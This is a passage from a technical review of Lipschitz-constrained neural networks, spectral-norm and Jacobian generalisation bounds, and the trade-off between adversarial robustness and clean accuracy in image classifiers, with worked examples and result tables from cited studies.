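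The better smoothing results probably come from a more accurate underlying network. When Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same 1-Lipschitz network on pet photographs, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy samples per image to do better. Constraining the layers reduces accuracy. When trained for accuracy alone, the 1-Lipschitz network classified 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the unconstrained version. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, which gives every class equal weight, was 51.8 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 64.6 for the unconstrained one. The 1-Lipschitz network trained this way also had margins too small for useful certificates.

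Pixel accuracy depends mostly on large areas such as roads and buildings. For the "person" class, the overlap was 47.4 without an attack, and the certificate guaranteed only 31.8 at a radius of 0.01 and 3.8 at 0.1. Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps in endoscopy images. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate guaranteed only that an attack would make the network miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

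## Bounds on generalisation from spectral norms and Jacobians

A certified radius describes a single image. The two quantities used to compute it, the margin and a limit on how fast the scores can change, also appear in generalisation bounds, which are theorems about accuracy on images the network has never seen. Under such a bound, if the training images are a random sample, the error rate on new images from the same source is very probably at most the error rate on the training images plus an extra term. This term can be computed from the trained network and the number of training images, n, without any test images. If it exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous, because no error rate can be higher than 1.

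Training picks the network after seeing the data, so the theorem usually has to hold at once for every network that training might have picked. The classical approach counts parameters, which for K layers of h units each gives an extra term of about √(K²h²/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) explains why this cannot account for the success of large networks. A large enough network can fit any labels, including random ones, but after training on random labels it does no better than guessing on new images. The parameter count is the same whether the labels are real or random, so a useful measure of complexity has to depend on the weights that training found.

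### Cells around the training images

The simplest argument that an insensitive network should generalise uses distances between images. Suppose every training image is more than a distance r from the decision boundary. Cover the set of possible images with balls of radius r/2, and split each ball into one cell per class. Two images in the same ball are at most r apart, so if a cell contains a training image, the network classifies every image in that cell correctly. The network can misclassify new images only in cells without training images, and random sampling limits how often new images fall into those cells.

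Sokolić and colleagues turn this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − τ over the choice of training images, the gap between the error rates on new and training images is at most

√(2 ln 2 · C · (2c/r)^k / n) + √(2 ln(1/τ) / n).

The number of cells is C(2c/r)^k, where C is the number of classes, k is the number of independent ways in which the images can vary, and c is a constant that describes the size and shape of the set of images.

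The Jacobian enters through r. For a training image with a given margin,

r ≥ margin / (√2 · largest ‖J(x)‖₂ in the ball of radius r around the image).

Replacing the largest Jacobian norm with the product of the layers' spectral norms gives a weaker bound, and using the product of their Frobenius norms gives an even weaker one. The paper multiplies the margin by √2 instead of dividing by it, which doubles the result. At x = (1, 1) in the two-layer example, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.47 on the distance to the boundary, but the true distance is 0.28.

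The Jacobian version does not depend on depth or width, which was new. Sokolić and colleagues compare it with an earlier bound for networks of K layers, which contains a factor of 2^(K−1), about 537 million for 30 layers, even if the product of the Frobenius norms stays fixed. They also point out that the choice of norm matters a lot, because if every weight matrix is orthogonal and of size h × h, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is h^(K/2).

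The exponent k makes the bound weak. If images varied in only 10 independent ways (k = 10) and r were a fifth of c, ten classes would give 10 × 10¹⁰ cells, and the first term would be about 1,700 for 50,000 training images. That term falls below 1 only with fewer than about 36,000 cells, which is fewer than the number of images. The distance r is also the smallest over the whole training set, so a single image close to the boundary can make the bound uninformative.

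Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) reach a similar result in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*. They add a multiple of the network's Lipschitz constant to the training loss and prove that the minimisers converge to a limit as the number of training points grows. The convergence rate does not depend on the number of layers, but it has the same exponential dependence on the dimension of the data.

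### Margins divided by the product of norms

Bartlett and colleagues avoid the exponent k by measuring the weights instead of covering the space of images. For any margin threshold γ > 0, their bound on the error rate for new images is

(share of training images with margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖_F · R · ln H / (γn) + √(ln(1/τ)/n)).

The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the training images, which is about √n times the length of a typical image. The first part of the extra term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if nothing else changes. H is the size of the largest layer, counting the input. The remaining quantity, R, is the spectral complexity:

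R = (ρ₁‖W₁‖₂ · … · ρ_K‖W_K‖₂) · (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖_rows / ‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The first bracket is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant, where ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the i-th activation function (1 for ReLU). The second bracket is a correction term, where ‖·‖_rows is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows and Mᵢ is a reference matrix fixed before training. For an ordinary network Mᵢ can be zero. For a residual network the identity matrix is a better choice, because the correction is then small when the weights are close to the identity.

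In the two-layer example, the product is 6, the correction is 4.0 and R is 24. Multiplying the second weight matrix by 10 multiplies both R and every margin by 10, so R/γ can stay the same. Nagarajan stresses in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), his thesis, that a margin bound without this normalisation would be invalid, because scaling up the weights could enlarge the margins.

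Bartlett and colleagues tested the normalisation on a version of AlexNet trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with random ones. The raw margins had similar distributions in both cases. After division by R and the size of the data, the margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels. During training, the product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but the product divided by the margin did not grow. Judged by normalised margins, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, as expected, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which fits the network's large test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay barely changed the normalised margins.

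They also found that adding uniform noise changed 5.86% of predictions for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, compared with 0.04% for images with large margins.

### A proof by adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound in a few pages. If no image is longer than B and no layer has more than h units, the extra term for a ReLU network is of order

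√((B² K² h ln(Kh) · ‖W₁‖₂² · … · ‖W_K‖₂² · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂² + ln(Kn/τ)) / (γ²n)).

The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomly chosen network. One fixes a probability distribution over weights, the prior, before seeing the data, and picks a second distribution after training, here the trained weights plus random noise. The bound is the training error plus a term that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far the second is from the prior. A network that tolerates a lot of noise in its weights can use a broad second distribution that stays close to the prior.

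1. Rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm. In a ReLU network this need not change the output, because a factor taken out of one layer can go into the next.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and use the same noise centred at zero as the prior.
3. Bound the effect of the noise. If Uᵢ is the noise in layer i and ‖Uᵢ‖₂ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖₂/K, the scores move by at most e · B · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂ · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂, where e ≈ 2.718. Each layer stretches the error it receives by at most (1 + 1/K)‖Wᵢ‖₂ and adds some error of its own, and (1 + 1/K)^K is always less than e.
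4. Choose σ small enough that, with probability at least ½, no score moves by γ/4 or more. The larger the product of the norms, the smaller σ has to be.
5. Compute the divergence, which is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². A small σ makes it large, and this is how the squared product of the norms enters the bound.
6. Return to the network without noise. No score has moved by γ/4 or more, so no margin has moved by as much as γ/2. Training images with margins above γ therefore remain correct under the noise, and a similar step carries the result from the noisy network back to the original one on new images.

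The choice of σ depends on the norms of the trained weights, which nobody knows before training. The proof therefore repeats the argument for a grid of possible norms and adds up the probabilities of failure.

The two-layer example illustrates step 3. Adding 0.1 to both diagonal entries of the first matrix changes the scores at (1, 1) by (0.1, 0.3), a vector of length 0.32, while the bound allows a change of length up to 1.15.

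Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound of Bartlett and colleagues is always at least as good as theirs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two match when all the units in a layer have weight vectors of the same length. Neyshabur and colleagues also find that, even if the product of the norms times B/γ is about 1, their bound can beat parameter counting only if the Frobenius norm of each matrix is much smaller than √(h/K) times its spectral norm. An orthogonal matrix has a Frobenius norm of √h times its spectral norm, the largest ratio possible. The orthogonal layers that keep a network's Lipschitz constant at 1 therefore make the correction term as large as it can be.

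### How large the bounds come out

A real design shows the scale. In their experiments on attacked inputs, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, trained a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The images had an average length of about 49 after rescaling. Suppose that the rows of all three weight matrices are orthogonal and have length 1, so that the product of the spectral norms is 1. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues supplies the constants that the Õ hides, and for 50,000 training images the factors are:

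| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Typical image length divided by √n | 0.219 |
| Constant and logarithms, 72 · ln(2H) · ln(n) | 6,796 |
| Product of the spectral norms | 1 |
| Correction term, from row sums of 512, 512 and 10 | 1,528 |
| All factors multiplied | 2.27 million |

The extra term is 2.27 million divided by γ. A larger γ makes it smaller, but this network cannot stretch its input, so the score vector of a typical image has a length of at most 49 and the image's margin is at most about 69. With γ = 69, the extra term is still about 33,000, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take more than 50 trillion images. Dropping the constant and both logarithms would leave 4.8, but the theorem does not justify dropping them. The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is weaker in theory but tighter for this network, at about 2,400 with the constants from its own proof.

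Ordinary networks are likely to do even worse, because the product of their layers' spectral norms can overestimate their true sensitivity. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, it did so by a factor of more than 1,000.

A vacuous bound can still be useful if it ranks networks correctly or leads to a good regulariser. Farnia and colleagues used their bound to find a regulariser.

### Bounds for attacked inputs

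Adversarial training often reaches nearly perfect accuracy on attacked training images and much lower accuracy on attacked test images. Farnia and colleagues therefore extended the PAC-Bayes argument to attacked inputs. They considered three attacks:

- FGM, a single step of length ε along the loss-input gradient;
- PGM, their name for projected gradient descent;
- WRM, which maximises the loss minus a penalty on the squared size of the perturbation.

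Attacks complicate the proof because the perturbation depends on the weights. Adding noise to the weights changes the gradient and therefore the direction of the attack. If the gradient is short, a little noise can turn it a long way. The theorems therefore assume that the loss-input gradient has a length of at least κ everywhere near the data. For FGM, the bound replaces B with B + ε and multiplies the product of the spectral norms by

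1 + (ε/κ) · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂ · Σᵢ ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖Wᵢ‖₂.

This factor is 1 + 5ε/κ for five layers of spectral norm 1, and 1 + 1,984ε/κ for five layers of norm 2. The bound is thus much more sensitive to the norms when inputs are attacked, which is the theoretical reason for combining adversarial training with spectral normalisation. For PGM, the bound stays finite for any number of steps if the product of the norms is small enough relative to κ and the step size.

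The assumptions exclude many networks. The activation function must have a smooth derivative, which rules out ReLU. The condition on κ also fails for very confident networks, and a gradient penalty pushes κ towards zero. Farnia and colleagues measured the gradients of a spectrally normalised AlexNet at its training images and found none close to zero, but the theorem also needs the condition to hold between the images. The multiplying factor is always at least 1, so these bounds cannot be smaller than the bound without an attack, which was already vacuous in the example above.

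In the experiments, they limited each layer's spectral norm to β with Gouk and colleagues' method, and used 500 held-out images to choose β from four to six candidate values. FGM and PGM changed each image by at most 5% of the average Euclidean norm of the images (2.44), and PGM took 15 steps. The table shows the accuracy (%) of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 under the attack used in training.

| Training | Training images | Test images | Training images, normalised | Test images, normalised |
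|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
| FGM | 98 | 54 | 93 | 63 |
| PGM | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| WRM | 100 | 61 | 76 | 65 |

Farnia and colleagues report that spectral normalisation raised test accuracy by 0.09 for FGM, 0.11 for PGM and 0.04 for WRM, though the rounded figures in their table give a gain of 0.12 for PGM. Under PGM, normalisation narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 49 points to 30, so the network still overfitted considerably. Without an attack, normalisation did not change AlexNet's accuracy.

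The experiments covered 42 combinations of data set, network and training method. Spectral normalisation raised test accuracy in 31 of them and lowered it in none. The largest gain, 17 percentage points, came from a fully connected network trained with WRM on CIFAR-10. Most results on MNIST hardly changed because accuracy was already high. Normalisation increased the training time of AlexNet with PGM by 5%.

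Normalising the reshaped kernel, as Miyato and colleagues do, worked less well than normalising the convolution itself. With a limit of 1.6 on the reshaped kernel, the true norms of AlexNet's two convolutional layers were 7.72 and 7.45. Accuracy on held-out images under PGM was 55%, compared with 60% when the limit applied to the layers themselves. This suggests that the true norm matters, at least in this network.

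These gains are relative to networks without other regularisation. In a separate comparison on AlexNet under PGM, accuracy on held-out images was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Weight decay alone achieved more than half of the gain from spectral normalisation. The attack was a single 15-step search, which is weaker than the attack ensembles used in later evaluations. The experiments are good evidence that spectral normalisation reduces overfitting in adversarial training, but they do not test whether the bound explains why.

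### The Jacobian across thousands of networks

If sensitivity governs generalisation, it should predict which trained networks do better on new images. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this experimentally but did not prove a bound. They trained thousands of fully connected networks, with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, and varied the activation function, initial weights, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data, they kept only networks that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 99.9% on CIFAR-100. This left 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100.

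Novak and colleagues computed the Jacobian of each network's softmax probabilities at every test image and averaged its Frobenius norm. Networks with a smaller average norm had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy on all four image data sets. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Correct labels instead of random ones, data augmentation, ReLU instead of a saturating activation, and small batches instead of the full training set each improved generalisation and lowered the Jacobian norm. Another measure, the number of times that ReLU units switch on or off along a path of shifted images, did not predict generalisation across networks of different sizes.

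The Jacobian norm was also smaller near the training images than elsewhere. Novak and colleagues measured it along closed paths through the input space that passed through three MNIST digits, and it dropped sharply close to each digit. Along random paths it stayed roughly constant. A global Lipschitz constant cannot capture this difference because it is a single bound for the whole input space.

The correlation supports the theorems less than it may seem to. Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the logits, the quantity in most of the bounds, predicted generalisation less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. The Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks as a network grows more confident, even if no decision changes. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because networks that generalise badly are less confident on test images. The results for single images fit this explanation.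 Images with the largest Jacobians were mostly misclassified, but the network misclassified some images with great confidence, and their Jacobians were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

### Tests of the spectral norm measures

The product of the spectral norms did much worse at predicting generalisation when networks differed in common training settings. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, trained with systematically varied settings. It tested whether a change in a measure goes with a change in generalisation when only one setting differs, which gives better evidence of a causal link than a single overall correlation does. The product of the spectral norms tended to rank networks in the wrong order, with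 larger products going with better generalisation. Bartlett and colleagues had compared correct with random labels, which makes a much larger difference than the training settings people usually choose between.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that even these averages hide failures. It tests 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, counting how often each predicts the wrong direction of change in generalisation in each of many experimental settings on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Across 1.6 million comparisons, every measure was always wrong in at least one setting. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, and its tests include the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm that appears in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

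### More data and larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found the more basic problem that these bounds can increase with the training set size n while the test error decreases. A bound that explains generalisation should decrease too. The formulas divide by √n, but they also contain the norms of the trained weights, which can grow with n. Four times as many images halve the factor 1/√n, so the bound rises if R/γ more than doubles.

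Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the general method may be at fault. The usual kind of bound limits the gap between training and test error for every network that training might produce. They constructed examples in which gradient descent provably finds a classifier with a small test error, yet any such bound is close to 1, even if it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent can reach. Their result does not rule out other kinds of bound. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound in 2017 by computing it numerically for particular trained networks instead of deriving a formula from the norms of the weights.

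Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that the set of all ReLU networks with a given product of norms can fit random labels to a degree proportional to that product. Refining the proof therefore cannot remove the product, and a better formula would need more information about the network. They ask whether an average slope, measured on the data, could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. The first bound of Sokolić and colleagues is a step in this direction because it uses the largest Jacobian near each training image. However, it needs the maximum over a whole ball, and Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient at the training images themselves can grossly underestimate the true Lipschitz constant.

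## Whether robustness must cost test accuracy

Many robust networks lose clean accuracy, although in theory a less sensitive network should do better on new images. The table compares clean accuracy, in per cent, with and without each kind of limit on sensitivity. Networks and training recipes differ between papers, so the useful comparison is within a row.

| Limit | Data | Without | With | Source |
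|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | MNIST, 1,000 images | 94.0 | 96.0 | Sokolić and colleagues |
| Jacobian penalty | CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | 55.7 | 62.8 | Sokolić and colleagues |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 89.2 | Jakubovitz and Giryes |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 5 | CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 81.5 | Jakubovitz and Giryes |
| Layer norms clipped at 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 94.7 | Sedghi and colleagues |
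| Loss-gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 93.6 | Finlay and Oberman |
| Loss-gradient penalty, λ = 1 | CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 91.0 | Finlay and Oberman |
| Curvature penalty | CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 81.2 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues |
| Loss-gradient penalty | ImageNet | 84.2 | 77.8 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | Cityscapes | 94.4 | 92.1 | Massena and colleagues |

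With few training images, the penalties raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. With the full data set, mild limits changed it by about a point and strong ones lowered it by up to 14. The number of images matters mainly because it affects overfitting. Even on ImageNet, a Jacobian penalty raised accuracy by 7 points when the network was trained without augmentation and overfitted badly. All the networks in the table that withstood a strong attack lost accuracy.

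### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce but lowered it when they were plentiful. They argue that this drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, and prove that it is for a task they constructed.

Each input in this task has a label of +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d further features is normally distributed with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these weak features predicts the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average predicts it 99.9% of the time, because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01.

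An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class, so that together they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The first feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the first feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 19% of inputs right under attack. The first feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, and the classifier is wrong on at most 1%, so when the first feature is wrong, the classifier must follow the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. Under attack, 95% of inputs have a correct first feature and misleading weak ones. The classifier can't distinguish these from the clean inputs on which it followed the weak features, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. The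 other 5% of attacked inputs, where every feature is misleading, cannot raise this maximum. More data would not help, because the limit follows from the data distribution.

Photographs may not resemble this task. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. But a correlation among existing classifiers can't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

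### Images of different classes are far apart

In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether classes of real images also overlap by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation budget is 0.031, and 0.737 on MNIST, where the budget is 0.1. SVHN and a subset of ImageNet classes were also well separated once a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images were removed.

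If any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust to perturbations of size up to r. Yang and colleagues construct one for any number of classes. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An image's true class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, so it cannot push a wrong class's score below the true class's. Huster and colleagues had earlier used the same idea for two classes.

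The proof does not give a method for training such a classifier, since a finite sample does not contain every possible image of a class. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in the data sets, and they note that the underlying classes may be closer together. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the data.

They compared several methods on one synthetic data set and four real ones to find out what goes wrong in training. The table covers three of the real data sets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 10-step PGD, in per cent.

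| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | ImageNet subset, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 0.0 | 93.5 / 7.9 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.6 / 93.7 | 80.7 / 21.3 | 88.5 / 62.1 |
| Local linearity | 99.6 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 22.1 | 93.4 / 52.6 |
| Adversarial training | 99.5 / 98.0 | 83.5 / 43.5 | 90.3 / 82.3 |
| TRADES, strong setting | 99.6 / 98.7 | 84.5 / 48.6 | 88.9 / 82.1 |

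The robust networks lost no clean test accuracy on MNIST, a few points on the ImageNet subset, where the allowed perturbations were small, and about 10 points on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images, so its robustness did not generalise well. Dropout narrowed the gap. On SVHN, adding it to a milder setting of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, which was still 2.6 points higher.

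### A small Lipschitz constant does not restrict the decisions

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent complicated decision boundaries in classification, contrary to a common explanation for their low accuracy. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels.

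They attribute much of the drop in accuracy to the cross-entropy loss, in which they multiply the scores by τ, the inverse of the temperature t in the offset loss for 1-Lipschitz networks.

A very small τ, like a high temperature, rewards larger margins on correctly classified images almost as much as correcting errors, so training may leave many images misclassified. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, the classifier that minimises this loss becomes barely better than guessing as τ approaches zero. A large τ raises training accuracy but leads to small certified radii and more overfitting.

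With a suitable loss temperature τ, a small 1-Lipschitz network without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The default of τ = 1 is therefore partly responsible for the poor reputation of these networks. Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images and found that networks with a larger τ needed more data to close the gap between training and test accuracy.

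A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not reduce accuracy by itself, since rescaling a network's outputs leaves its decisions unchanged, but rescaling adds no robustness either. A robust network needs large margins as well as correct decisions, and learning both is harder than learning correct decisions alone.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A classifier with large margins may also need many more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy data very closely. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

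- The model has p parameters of moderate size, and its output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs have d dimensions, a typical length of about 1, and satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
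- The labels contain noise, with variance σ² that no function of the input can predict.

Suppose that the model's average squared error on n training examples is below σ² by some amount s, so that it has fitted part of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ (s/σ) √(nd/p).

The main idea is easiest to see for a model that fits random labels of 1 and −1 exactly.

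1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its output is almost always close to its average, so it cannot often equal both 1 and −1. At least one of these values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels occur many times among the n examples, which are independent, so the probability that this function fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
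4. This probability is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which gives the bound on L.

Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them with L bounded by a constant takes about nd. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd is also enough when the inputs are well separated, because a model can place a small bump of the right height at each training example, using d numbers for the position and one for the height.

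MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. But the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This puts the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit between 0.9 and 9 million. A model with only 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 4 to 12 to fit the noise. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. This is roughly consistent with the estimate, although the sharp rise came earlier than predicted. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, since the theorem concerns training error and ℓ2 distance, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

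The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. Hu and colleagues' largest LipNeXt has 2 billion, so no one has yet tested the prediction with a Lipschitz network.

The universal law of robustness doesn't show that robustness must lower test accuracy. Its bound doesn't apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise in the labels, and fitting that noise doesn't improve accuracy on new images. The law is better evidence that small networks cannot be smooth and also fit every training label.

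Later work weakens the case for a factor of d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and one of its bounds is of order √(n/p), which does not depend on d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds for these inputs if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For much larger models the guaranteed bound falls to about n√d/p, and Peter shows that this weakening is unavoidable for some distributions. Large models are not necessarily robust, either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of model stayed sensitive however many parameters it had.

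### More data and generated images

Since robust networks fit their training images much better than new ones, more data should reduce the cost of robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images from CIFAR-10 image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images with the formula

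loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E remains, and it is smaller when the generated images are more realistic.

According to the formula, the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. Following its recommendations, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from the previous best of 71.1%, and 93.7% clean accuracy. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 in Finlay and Oberman's tests had a clean accuracy of 83.7%. The two experiments differ in network and training method as well as data, but they suggest that much of the usual loss of clean accuracy can be avoided. The best ordinary networks are close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so some loss remains.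 As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024.

Some of the remaining error may come from attacked images that no longer show their labelled class. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%. The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and that some clearly showed another. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was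 79.5%. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the result qualifies Yang and colleagues' argument, because an image can be far from every image of another class in the data set and still look like another class after a change of 8/255.

Training on generated images also helps networks with certificates. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images and certified it at three ℓ2 radii. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest radii, in per cent.

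| Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

Extra data improved both clean and certified accuracy. The largest network came within about a point of the clean accuracy of Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, although that network was far smaller and trained only on the original images. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised the 256-million-weight network's clean accuracy from 57.4% to 62.1% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 44.1% to 51.2%.

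Prach and Lampert studied how data size affects 1-Lipschitz classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). According to Brau and colleagues, they found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. This rate cannot continue indefinitely, since ten doublings would add 50 points to networks that already certify over 70% of images at the smallest radius. Brau and colleagues put the gain from generated images at up to 8 points, less than two doublings would add at that rate. Generated images therefore seem to help much less than the same number of new photographs would.

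### Choosing the limit by calibration

Even with data and network size fixed, a designer must choose how tightly to limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, propose choosing the limit by calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 80%. The usual remedy for poor calibration is to divide a trained network's scores by a temperature T, which leaves every certified radius unchanged, but limiting the Lipschitz constant during training changes what the network learns and can make it more robust.

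Their method, Lipschitz Scaling Training, holds back a tenth of the training images. After each pass through the rest, it finds the T that best calibrates the network on the held-back images and replaces the limit L with L/T. The limit therefore tightens when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens when it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final value, about 35. The method then fixes L and trains on all the images, which raised clean accuracy by at most half a point on three data sets.

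Chiron and colleagues compared the method with fixed limits on CIFAR-10, using versions of an 18-layer residual network. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The other columns give accuracy in per cent. The AutoAttack budget is an ℓ2 distance of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Calibration error | AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
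| Ordinary | 93.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 7.7 | 61.9 | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
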